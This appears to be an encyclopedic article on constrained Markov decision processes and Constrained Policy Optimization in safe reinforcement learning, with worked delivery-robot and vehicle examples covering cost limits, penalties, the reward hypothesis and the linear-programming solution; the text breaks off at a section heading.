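# Constrained Markov decision processes and constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning

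## Markov decision processes and learning by trial and error

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice in which a decision-maker gathers as much reward as it can while keeping one or more separately counted costs within stated limits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, use the model to express safety requirements. The reward measures success at the task, and the costs count collisions, damage or other harm. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm that trains neural networks under such limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and described it as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind with approximate guarantees at every step of training.

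The approach has since spread, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls CMDPs the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. However, the guarantees concern average cost and assume a single fixed model of how the world responds to the program's actions.

### States, actions and policies

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building can be modelled as an unconstrained Markov decision process (MDP). At each moment, the *state* includes where the robot is, how much charge it has, whether it is carrying a parcel, and who is standing nearby. The robot picks an *action*, such as rolling forward, turning or waiting. A *transition model*, $P(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Rolling forward on dry carpet almost always moves the robot one step,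 but on a wet floor it may slide. A *reward function* assigns a number to each transition, here 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. The MDP also has a start distribution, which describes where the robot is likely to begin, and a discount factor, explained below.

The "Markov" assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Whoever builds the model therefore has to include in the state any earlier event that still matters, such as the robot finding the lift out of order ten minutes ago. If the robot's sensors reveal only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, for which computing the best behaviour is usually infeasible.

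An action in an MDP brings an immediate reward or loss and also changes the situation in which later decisions are made. Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their handbook on MDPs, treat this as the defining feature of the model and note that the action with the largest immediate profit may be a poor choice given what follows. For example, a robot that makes one more delivery on a nearly flat battery earns a reward of 1 but then blocks a corridor for the afternoon.

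A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is *stationary* if it depends only on the current state, not on the time or history. It may be deterministic, with one action per state, or randomised. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the classical result for discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions: at least one deterministic policy is best from every state. With limits on cost, the best policy may have to randomise, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, and it may depend on where the robot starts.

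### Return, value and advantage

The *return* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions on one run, and the expectation averages over the trajectories that the policy and the transition model can produce. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards, which keeps the infinite sum finite and favours policies that collect rewards sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma=0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15}=0.86$ if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

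A discount factor of $\gamma$ gives an effective horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a robot that acts ten times a second, $\gamma=0.95$ means a horizon of about two seconds. An event half a minute away, or 300 steps, is weighted at about one five-millionth of its undiscounted value. This is harmless for a robot that balances a pole. It matters more for safety, because Achiam and colleagues discount costs by the same factor as rewards, so harm in the distant future also receives very little weight.

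Learning algorithms need to know more than how good a policy is overall. They need to know which of its actions to favour, and three functions supply that. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from state $s$ onward if the robot follows $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return if the robot first takes action $a$ in $s$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The *advantage* is the difference:

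$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the robot stands at a junction where the parcel's destination is 15 steps away through the lobby and 17 steps away by a back corridor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the lobby has an action-value of 0.860 and the corridor 0.843. If the current policy chooses between them with equal probability, the value of the junction is 0.8515, and the advantages are +0.0086 for the lobby and −0.0086 for the corridor. If the policy instead chooses the lobby nine times in ten, the routes are unchanged, but the advantages become +0.0017 and −0.0154 because the junction's value has risen towards the lobby's action-value. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates advantage with chess, where the advantage of a move is what it gains over the player's habit.

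These numbers don't reflect the fact that the lobby is full of people, because the reward is based only on parcels. By that measure, the lobby is the better route. The same three functions can be defined for cost by replacing the reward function with the cost function. The lobby route may well be much worse in cost even if it has a small advantage in reward.

### Learning a policy from sampled trajectories

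If the building were small and its transition model were known, a computer could calculate the best policy directly. Usually, though, the robot's camera and motors produce a practically endless range of states, and nobody knows the exact transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning therefore relies on experience. The learning system, called the agent, acts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy based on what happened.

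CPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, describe the set-up: a neural network takes in the state and puts out action probabilities, and its weights $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy. Learning means nudging $\theta$ in the direction that raises the return. The difficulty is that a change in $\theta$ alters both what the robot does in each state and which states it gets to, and the second effect depends on the unknown transition model. What Sutton and colleagues proved is that the gradient has a form in which no derivative of the state distribution appears. In the version most algorithms use, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

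$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy itself produces, with later visits discounted. An average of that kind is something an algorithm can estimate from samples. It lets the robot run for a while, works out for each action whether the rewards that followed were better or worse than the value function had predicted, and then raises the probability of the actions that beat the prediction and lowers the rest. A second neural network usually supplies the prediction. The older REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in its full form in 1992, does without a learned value function, and by Sutton and colleagues' account it learns much more slowly.

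At the junction, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of choosing the lobby as $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the return with respect to $\theta$ is then $p(1-p)(0.860-0.843)$, about 0.0043 when $p$ is one half. Because the slope is positive, each update makes the lobby more likely, though the slope shrinks towards zero as $p$ nears 1. If nothing else intervenes, the robot ends up choosing the lobby on almost every trip.

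A batch of experience is useful only briefly, because its samples describe the policy that gathered them and no longer give the correct gradient once the policy has changed. *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, from OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, warns that an algorithm which keeps optimising on one batch will usually badly damage the policy's performance, even as the loss continues to fall. Later methods therefore use a trust region to limit how far a single update can move the policy. The agent must also keep collecting fresh data in the world, using whatever half-trained policy it has at the time.

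### The safe exploration problem

That second consequence matters for safety because a policy-gradient algorithm needs samples in which the agent took a bad action to find out that the action is bad. The delivery robot learns about lobbies by driving through them. If, to use invented figures, it needs 10,000 trips to learn and hits somebody's ankle on one trip in a hundred, it will have hit a hundred ankles by the end of training, however safe the final policy is. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that may damage itself, the plant or the people working next to it while it learns to assemble a new product.

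Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, call this the safe exploration problem and treat it as a natural consequence of trial and error. Their examples go beyond robots. A system that manages a power grid could damage it while learning, and one that answers medical questions could mislead someone in an emergency. They explain that the problem had been easy to overlook because most of the field's successes had come in simulators, where a crash does no harm. They expected training to move into the real world, since interactions with people and very complex systems are hard to simulate faithfully. Whenever that shift happens, any agent that still explores outside the simulator faces the problem.

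In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that algorithms with strong guarantees of thorough exploration tend to rely on *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. Under that assumption every mistake is recoverable, so an algorithm can simply favour whatever it has tried least. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Most physical systems, they write, would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. A novice pilot of a model helicopter instead repeatedly lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

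Moldovan and Abbeel defined this caution formally. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether such policies exist is NP-hard in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm solves a constrained MDP as one of its steps. It explored better than the classical methods in their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain.

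The definition suits helicopters better than offices. Ray and colleagues object that it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, and handing over a parcel is presumably a good one. It can also allow harm, since a robot that knocks someone down and then drives home satisfies the definition unless the state includes the injury. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's observations still applies, though. They construct an MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in how often they take it. Forbidding bad states and actions is therefore not enough in general, and a definition of safety has to apply to whole policies, as a limit on a policy's total cost does.

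### From inventory control to safe learning

Constrained MDPs are much older than this use of them. Bellman, Shapley, Howard and others developed MDPs in the 1950s. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, research until about 1980 centred on dynamic programming, which in its classical form needs a single objective. Problems with several criteria needed other methods, such as linear programming, which had been available for MDPs since 1960. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of MDPs with added constraints to one chapter of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. He gives the example of minimising a warehouse's total costs while keeping shortages below a given number.

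Telecommunications gave researchers another reason to study constrained Markov decision processes. An operator whose network carries voice, video and data together may have to guarantee each customer limits on delay and lost traffic. Eitan Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* surveys this problem at length. His 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the theory a unified treatment, and the publisher Routledge's description still reflects the telecommunications origin, with a single controller that has several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput. Work on safe learning generally cites this book for the framework. Kushwaha and colleagues even credit Altman with introducing it, although Kallenberg's evidence dates the framework to about three decades before the book.

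The classical methods solve problems with finitely many states and a known transition model, but controlling a walking robot with a neural network involves neither. By 2017 there were some learning algorithms for constrained problems, including ones that eventually converged to a policy within the limits. Achiam and colleagues found no method for continuous problems that also kept every intermediate policy within the limits, so they designed CPO to do this. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, with safety specified separately from the task.

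## How a constrained problem separates safety cost from task reward

A constrained MDP contains everything in an ordinary MDP, plus one or more cost functions and a limit on each. In the notation of Achiam and colleagues, the cost function $C_i(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition, just as the reward function does, and $d_i$ is the corresponding limit. The *cost return* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of that cost:

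$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[C_i(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma\,C_i(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2\,C_i(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\cdots\big]$$

A policy is *feasible* if all its cost returns are within their limits. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return:

$$\Pi_C=\{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \ \text{ for every } i\},\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C} J(\pi)$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses cost only to determine which policies are feasible, then ranks those policies by reward alone. A policy slightly over a cost limit therefore ranks below every feasible policy, even if its return is higher. Two feasible policies with the same return are tied, even if one does ten times as much harm. Achiam and colleagues search only among stationary policies. Under mild conditions, this doesn't reduce the best achievable return, because at least one optimal policy of a CMDP is stationary.

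In the delivery robot example, every trip now starts at the junction again, and the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each collision with a person. With invented figures, the expected discounted cost of a trip is 0.020 through the lobby and 0.002 by the back corridor, and the limit is 0.010. If the robot chooses the lobby with probability $p$, its return is $0.843+0.017p$ and its cost return is $0.002+0.018p$. Without a limit, the best choice is $p=1$. The limit caps $p$ at 4/9, so the best feasible policy takes the lobby on about 44% of trips and has a return of 0.8506.

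### Costs, limits and units

The designer of a constrained problem has to decide what counts as a cost, how much of it to allow and over what period. Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 paper, reports a cost at every step but leaves the limit to the designer. By default the cost is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged all the hazards into one such signal, so a step in which the robot nudges a fragile vase counts as much towards the limit as a step in which it hits a moving obstacle. A designer who thinks one of these is worse needs either different cost values or a separate limit for each.

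The limit is easy to get wrong because researchers state it in different units. Ray and colleagues use an undiscounted count per episode, an episode being one run of the task from start to finish. The definition above uses a discounted sum. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost return, and notes that many safe-learning tasks set it as an episode total. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion. If the designer allows $K$ cost events in an episode of $N$ steps, and the events are evenly spread, the equivalent discounted limit is

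$$d=\frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With 25 events allowed in 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the equivalent discounted limit is $0.025\times 100$, or about 2.5. Someone who enters 25 as the limit in an algorithm that discounts costs allows ten times as many events as intended, about 250 per episode.

The assumption that events are evenly spread strongly affects the discounted cost. If all 25 events fall in the first 25 steps, their discounted cost is about 22. If they all fall in the last 25, it is about 0.001. A discounted limit of 2.5 would rule out the first pattern and allow the second, though the same number of people get hurt. An undiscounted count avoids this problem, but the rate it implies depends on the length of the episode, since 25 events are 2.5% of 1,000 steps and 5% of 500.

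Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both difficulties by stating limits as rates. They set each cost to 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, then average it over all the steps in a batch with equal weight. A limit of 0.01 on standing in lava then means the agent may stand in lava up to 1% of the time. With costs on an arbitrary scale, a designer may not know what limit is reasonable. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the range of its costs.

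### The fixed-penalty alternative

The older way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The designer picks a coefficient $\lambda$ and trains the agent on $r-\lambda C$. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm will run on it without new theory or software.

At the junction, the penalised return is $(0.843-0.002\lambda)+(0.017-0.018\lambda)\,p$, which rises with $p$ if $\lambda$ is below 0.944 and falls if $\lambda$ is above it. With $\lambda=0.9$ the robot always takes the lobby and incurs twice the permitted cost, while with $\lambda=1$ it always takes the corridor and incurs a fifth of the permitted cost. At the threshold, every value of $p$ gives the same return, so even with the perfect coefficient, maximising the return does not single out the 44% policy.

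One of Ray and colleagues' two objections to fixed penalties is that no invertible map connects a desired level of safety with the right coefficient, or at least none that a designer could check before running the algorithm. At the junction, the break-even coefficient is the lobby's extra reward divided by its extra cost, 0.017/0.018, and a designer who knew both numbers would already know most of what training is supposed to find out. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In constrained learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

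Their other objection is that even a coefficient that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent within its limits during training. This is true, but neither does formulating the problem as a CMDP. A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself provide a way to explore within the limits. The algorithm has to do that, and algorithms for the same CMDP differ widely in how well they do it. The difficulty of choosing a coefficient is therefore the better argument for the formalism itself.

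Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the case to deep learning in general. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be set to zero. Finding a penalty coefficient that gives roughly this result takes seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that constraints help accountability, because anyone can check a stated limit and see when it has been relaxed. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

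Constrained methods still need some tuning. The simplest ones adjust the coefficient during training, and someone has to choose how fast. Ramirez and colleagues found this speed easy to choose in a small classification task, where a wide range of speeds worked but none of the fixed coefficients they tried did. The choice can be harder in reinforcement learning. Achiam and colleagues call the speed an important setting for such methods, because the limit has little force if the coefficient changes too slowly and the agent becomes overcautious if it changes too fast.

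Another kind of penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. At the junction, subtracting $\rho\,\max(0,\,J_C-d)$ from the return makes the 44% policy the unique best one for any $\rho$ above 0.944. *CSPO* (2026) explains that penalties with a sharp corner at the limit, like this one, can match the constrained problem exactly under some further conditions. Smooth penalties, such as the squared excess, typically match it only as the coefficient grows without bound, and large coefficients make training noisier and policies overcautious. Ramirez and colleagues reasonably exempt this family from their criticism, since the designer still has to state a limit. These penalties also can't be applied by just adjusting the reward at each step, because the excess depends on the policy's average cost over all its trips.

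### Two experiments with fixed penalties

Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earns the most reward by running fast around a circle of radius 10, but it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends more than 3 units from the centre line. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the safe strip. The limit on discounted cost was 10, with runs of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.995. By the conversion above, that allows about 27 unsafe steps per run if they are evenly spread.

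"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO builds, using fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50 for TRPO. With a coefficient of 1, the TRPO agents maximised reward but incurred massive costs. With 5, they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which calculates its own coefficient at each update, reached the intended trade-off. Both methods used the same modified cost, which added the predicted probability of entering the unsafe area within the next 20 steps.

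The experiment tested three coefficients on one task, so it does not show that every fixed penalty fails. A coefficient between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a designer would have needed more training runs to find it and would have had to repeat the search after changing the robot or the reward.

Another result from Ant-Circle suggests that the right coefficient also changes during training, since a penalty large enough for a robot that can barely walk may be far too small once it can run. When Achiam and colleagues used a method that adjusts the coefficient gradually, costs stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked.

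Roy and colleagues, who worked with the video-game company Ubisoft, measured how the difficulty grows with the number of requirements. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination:

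| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer grid or a better search would probably have found a good combination in the last case, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and the designer has no guide to where the good ones are.

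If the designer sets limits instead of weights, they specify the three percentages and an algorithm adjusts the weights during a single run. Roy and colleagues found that this worked for each of five requirements separately. When they imposed all five at once, the agent met every limit but failed the task entirely, because it had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not improve on without breaking a limit in the process. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Letting that constraint's weight also boost the main reward made learning faster. The same approach then worked with four requirements in a larger, more realistic game world, after up to 50 million training steps.

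A constrained specification is easier to write, but safety and reward still conflict during training. *FAITH* (2026) argues that an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task under fixed penalties, adaptive penalties, and methods that alternate between raising reward and reducing cost.

Roy and colleagues' fix also makes reward and constraint harder to tell apart, since it treats task success as a constraint too. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines robot tasks using only constraints, so nobody has to design a reward function or tune its weights by hand.

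### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers doubt that a separate cost is needed in principle. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. If the hypothesis is right, some reward function captures the desired balance between deliveries and bumps, and a constraint is at most a convenient way of finding it.

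*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. It shows that a reward function can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over when the same event comes before each of two histories. Constrained goals can violate two of the standard four, *independence* and *continuity*.

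Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The junction provides a counterexample. The corridor is preferable to the lobby because only the corridor is feasible. Suppose C is a day at the charging point, with no reward and no cost. A coin toss between the corridor and the charger has a return of 0.4215 and a cost of 0.001, while one between the lobby and the charger has a return of 0.430 and a cost of exactly 0.010. Both tosses are feasible, and the one with the lobby is preferable because its return is higher.

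Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the 44% policy, B the corridor and C the lobby. The 44% policy is already at the limit, so mixing in any further chance of the lobby makes it infeasible and hence worse than the corridor. Therefore, no gamble between the 44% policy and the lobby is exactly as good as the corridor.

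A limit on average cost lets quiet days offset more dangerous ones. It seems odd to apply this to safety, so that a robot may take the more dangerous route because it spends half its days at the charger. These results could therefore count against constrained goals, but the same reasoning seems sensible for other limits, such as an annual emissions allowance. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions for the hypothesis without affirming or refuting it.

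Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) concludes more firmly that CMDPs are different from MDPs, and that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes such constraints. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise count constrained MDPs among the problems that a reward function fixed over time cannot express. Szepesvári still defends a practical version of the hypothesis, that research should concentrate on single-reward problems first. Many constrained algorithms repeatedly improve a policy on a weighted sum of reward and cost while adjusting the weights, so better methods for ordinary MDPs help with constrained ones too.

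For a designer, the objection from Roy and colleagues may matter more than the axioms. Even if a suitable reward function exists, it may be too complex for a person to write down. Ray and colleagues apply the hypothesis to constraints, arguing that if reward functions can describe any goal, then cost functions, which have the same form, can describe a vast range of constraints. They also conjecture that a cost function is easier to reuse than a reward function, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. A designer can still get the cost function wrong, just as with a reward function.

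### Multi-objective learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning also keep the quantities separate, but they don't set a limit on any of them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for this approach in reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had maintained that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and that methods built on it are more general. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using a single number leaves no room for goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. In the junction example, a penalty of 0.944 sets an exchange rate between parcels and bruised ankles, which some people would refuse to do.

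Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because they think safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make a system usefully safer. The limit marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent. This assumption is plausible for motor wear or time spent near a hazard, but less convincing for injuries, where one fewer is always an improvement. A CMDP gives the robot no incentive to reduce injuries below the limit if doing so would lower its reward.

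A multi-objective method can instead compute a range of policies, each best for a different weighting of the objectives, for someone to choose from afterwards. For the delivery robot, the building manager would see that switching from the corridor to the lobby raises the return by 2% and the cost tenfold, and might well choose the corridor for every trip. With a CMDP, the manager has to set the limit of 0.010 before seeing those figures. This is not a problem if a regulator or a safety standard has already fixed the number, and Ramirez and colleagues limit their own argument to non-negotiable requirements like these. For softer preferences, they accept that penalties or multi-objective methods may fit better.

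## Solving the constrained problem when the environment is known

If a CMDP has finitely many states and actions, and the designer knows its transition model, a computer can find the best feasible policy exactly. It can do this by searching over how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of over policies directly.

A problem with a single state illustrates most of the theory. At each step a vehicle drives fast, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 1 and no cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Always driving fast therefore has a return of 20 and a cost return of 10, while always driving slowly has a return of 10 and a cost return of 0. The limit on the cost return is 4.

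### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancy measure add up to 1. If the vehicle drives fast with probability 0.4 at every step, its occupancy measure is 0.4 for fast and 0.6 for slow. The probabilities $p_t(s,a)$ depend on the start distribution and the transition model as well as the policy, so the same policy generally has a different occupancy measure in a different environment.

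Return and cost return are both weighted sums of these frequencies:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,C_i(s,a)$$

If a reward or cost depends on the next state, $r(s,a)$ and $C_i(s,a)$ are averages over the possible next states. For the 40% policy, the return is $10\,(0.4\times2+0.6\times1)=14$ and the cost return is $10\times0.4=4$. Kushwaha and colleagues omit the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from these sums, which changes the units of the limit. In their version, the vehicle's limit would have to be 0.4. A limit of 4 would have no effect, because the sum can never exceed 1.

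Not every set of frequencies is possible, since an agent can only act in a state that it has reached. The *flow equations* express this. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a)$$

where $\mu$ is the start distribution. The left side is the total frequency of $s'$. The right side adds up the two ways of getting there, by starting in $s'$ or by arriving from some state on the previous step. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. For the vehicle, the equations reduce to the requirement that the two frequencies add up to 1.

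### The linear program

The return, the limits and the flow equations are all linear in $\rho$. Finding the best feasible occupancy measure is therefore a *linear program*, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, for which fast and reliable software has existed for decades:

$$\max_{\rho\ge0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,C_i(s,a)\le d_i\ \text{ and the flow equations}$$

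The policy then follows by division:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits that state and any action will do. The method works because the linear program has a solution exactly when the CMDP has a feasible policy, and the policy obtained by division is optimal. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) restate this theorem from Altman's book in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For the vehicle, the limit requires $10\,\rho(\text{fast})\le4$, so the best policy is to drive fast 40% of the time, which gives a return of 14.

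The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair. This is manageable for a warehouse with a few thousand stock levels, but a robot with ten sensors that each distinguish ten levels has ten billion states. The method also assumes that the transition probabilities are exact. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, points out that people usually estimate them from past data, so the computed policy may not be the best one in practice.

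### Why stationary policies are enough

A policy could also use its history, for example by driving fast at first and slowly later. Suppose the vehicle drives fast for four steps, which uses 3.439 of its cost limit of 4. On the fifth step it drives fast with probability 0.855, which uses the remaining 0.561, and from then on it drives slowly. The return is again 14 and the cost return is 4. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the one that drives fast 40% of the time forever.

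Such a match always exists in a finite discounted CMDP, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof. Dividing the occupancy measure of any policy, history-dependent or not, as above gives a stationary policy. The state frequencies of the original policy satisfy the flow equations for the new one. Those equations have only one solution for a fixed stationary policy, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return and cost returns. It is therefore enough to search among stationary policies.

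The proof relies on a single discount factor for rewards and costs. When the factors differ, the best policy may be stationary only from some step onward, according to *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995). *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* finds that maximising the long-run average reward, without discounting, can require a randomised and non-stationary policy. This happens in problems where, under some policies, the process can enter any of several separate groups of states and never leave that group.

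*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) proves that an optimal stationary policy exists for continuous states and actions under some technical conditions. The main ones are that the set of actions in each state is compact (for example, a closed range of motor torques), transitions and rewards satisfy certain continuity conditions, and rewards do not grow too fast.

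### How much randomness the best policy needs

The best stationary policy for the vehicle has to randomise. The only deterministic alternatives are always driving fast, which breaks the limit, and always driving slowly, which gives up 4 of the 14 units of return.

Even a CMDP with many states needs little randomness. With $K$ limits, there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $K$ more actions in total than a deterministic one. With one limit, this policy is deterministic everywhere except perhaps in one state, where it chooses randomly between two actions. Three limits might require a random choice between two actions in each of three states, or between four actions in one state.

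The bound comes from the linear program. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of limits. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most $K$ extra. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound to countably many states and proves that a policy like the four-steps-then-slow one always exists, with limited randomisation early on and none after some step.

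When there is only one limit, adjusting it slightly often changes only the action probabilities in the state where the policy randomises. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that the same two actions remain optimal over a range of limits. For the vehicle, the best share of fast driving is $d/10$ for any limit $d$ between 0 and 10.

Even a little randomness in a policy may be unwelcome. Szepesvári notes in his post that a self-driving car whose decisions depend on a dice roll is hard to justify, because it raises questions of accountability. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, because a method for doing so could also determine whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

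Some continuous problems are an exception. Feinberg and colleagues show that a deterministic stationary policy can be optimal if neither the start distribution nor any transition gives a positive probability to any single state. Roughly speaking, the policy can use the last decimal places of the robot's position instead of a coin toss.

### Dependence on the starting point

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which this fails when cost is limited. In terms of rooms, a robot starts in the left room with probability $\beta$ and in the right room otherwise, and only its first step counts. Staying in the left room earns nothing. Crossing to the right room earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. Staying in the right room earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of −1, which is a credit. The expected cost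 must not exceed 0.

If the robot always starts on the left, it is not allowed to cross. If $\beta=0.75$, it should cross one time in three, and if $\beta=0.6$, two times in three. At $\beta=0.5$ or below, it should always cross. The credits from runs that start on the right offset the crossings in runs that start on the left.

This dependence also undermines dynamic programming, the standard way to solve ordinary MDPs. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. With $\beta=0.75$, the best policy crosses from the left room one time in three. From the left room alone, its expected cost is 1/3, which exceeds the limit. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that an undiscounted problem can even have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. The difficulty disappears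 if the limit applies to each run instead of to the average over runs.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) recovers a form of the principle by changing the limit in the states the agent reaches later. In the two rooms, the limit would be 1/3 on the left and −1 on the right, which average to 0 when $\beta=0.75$.

### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

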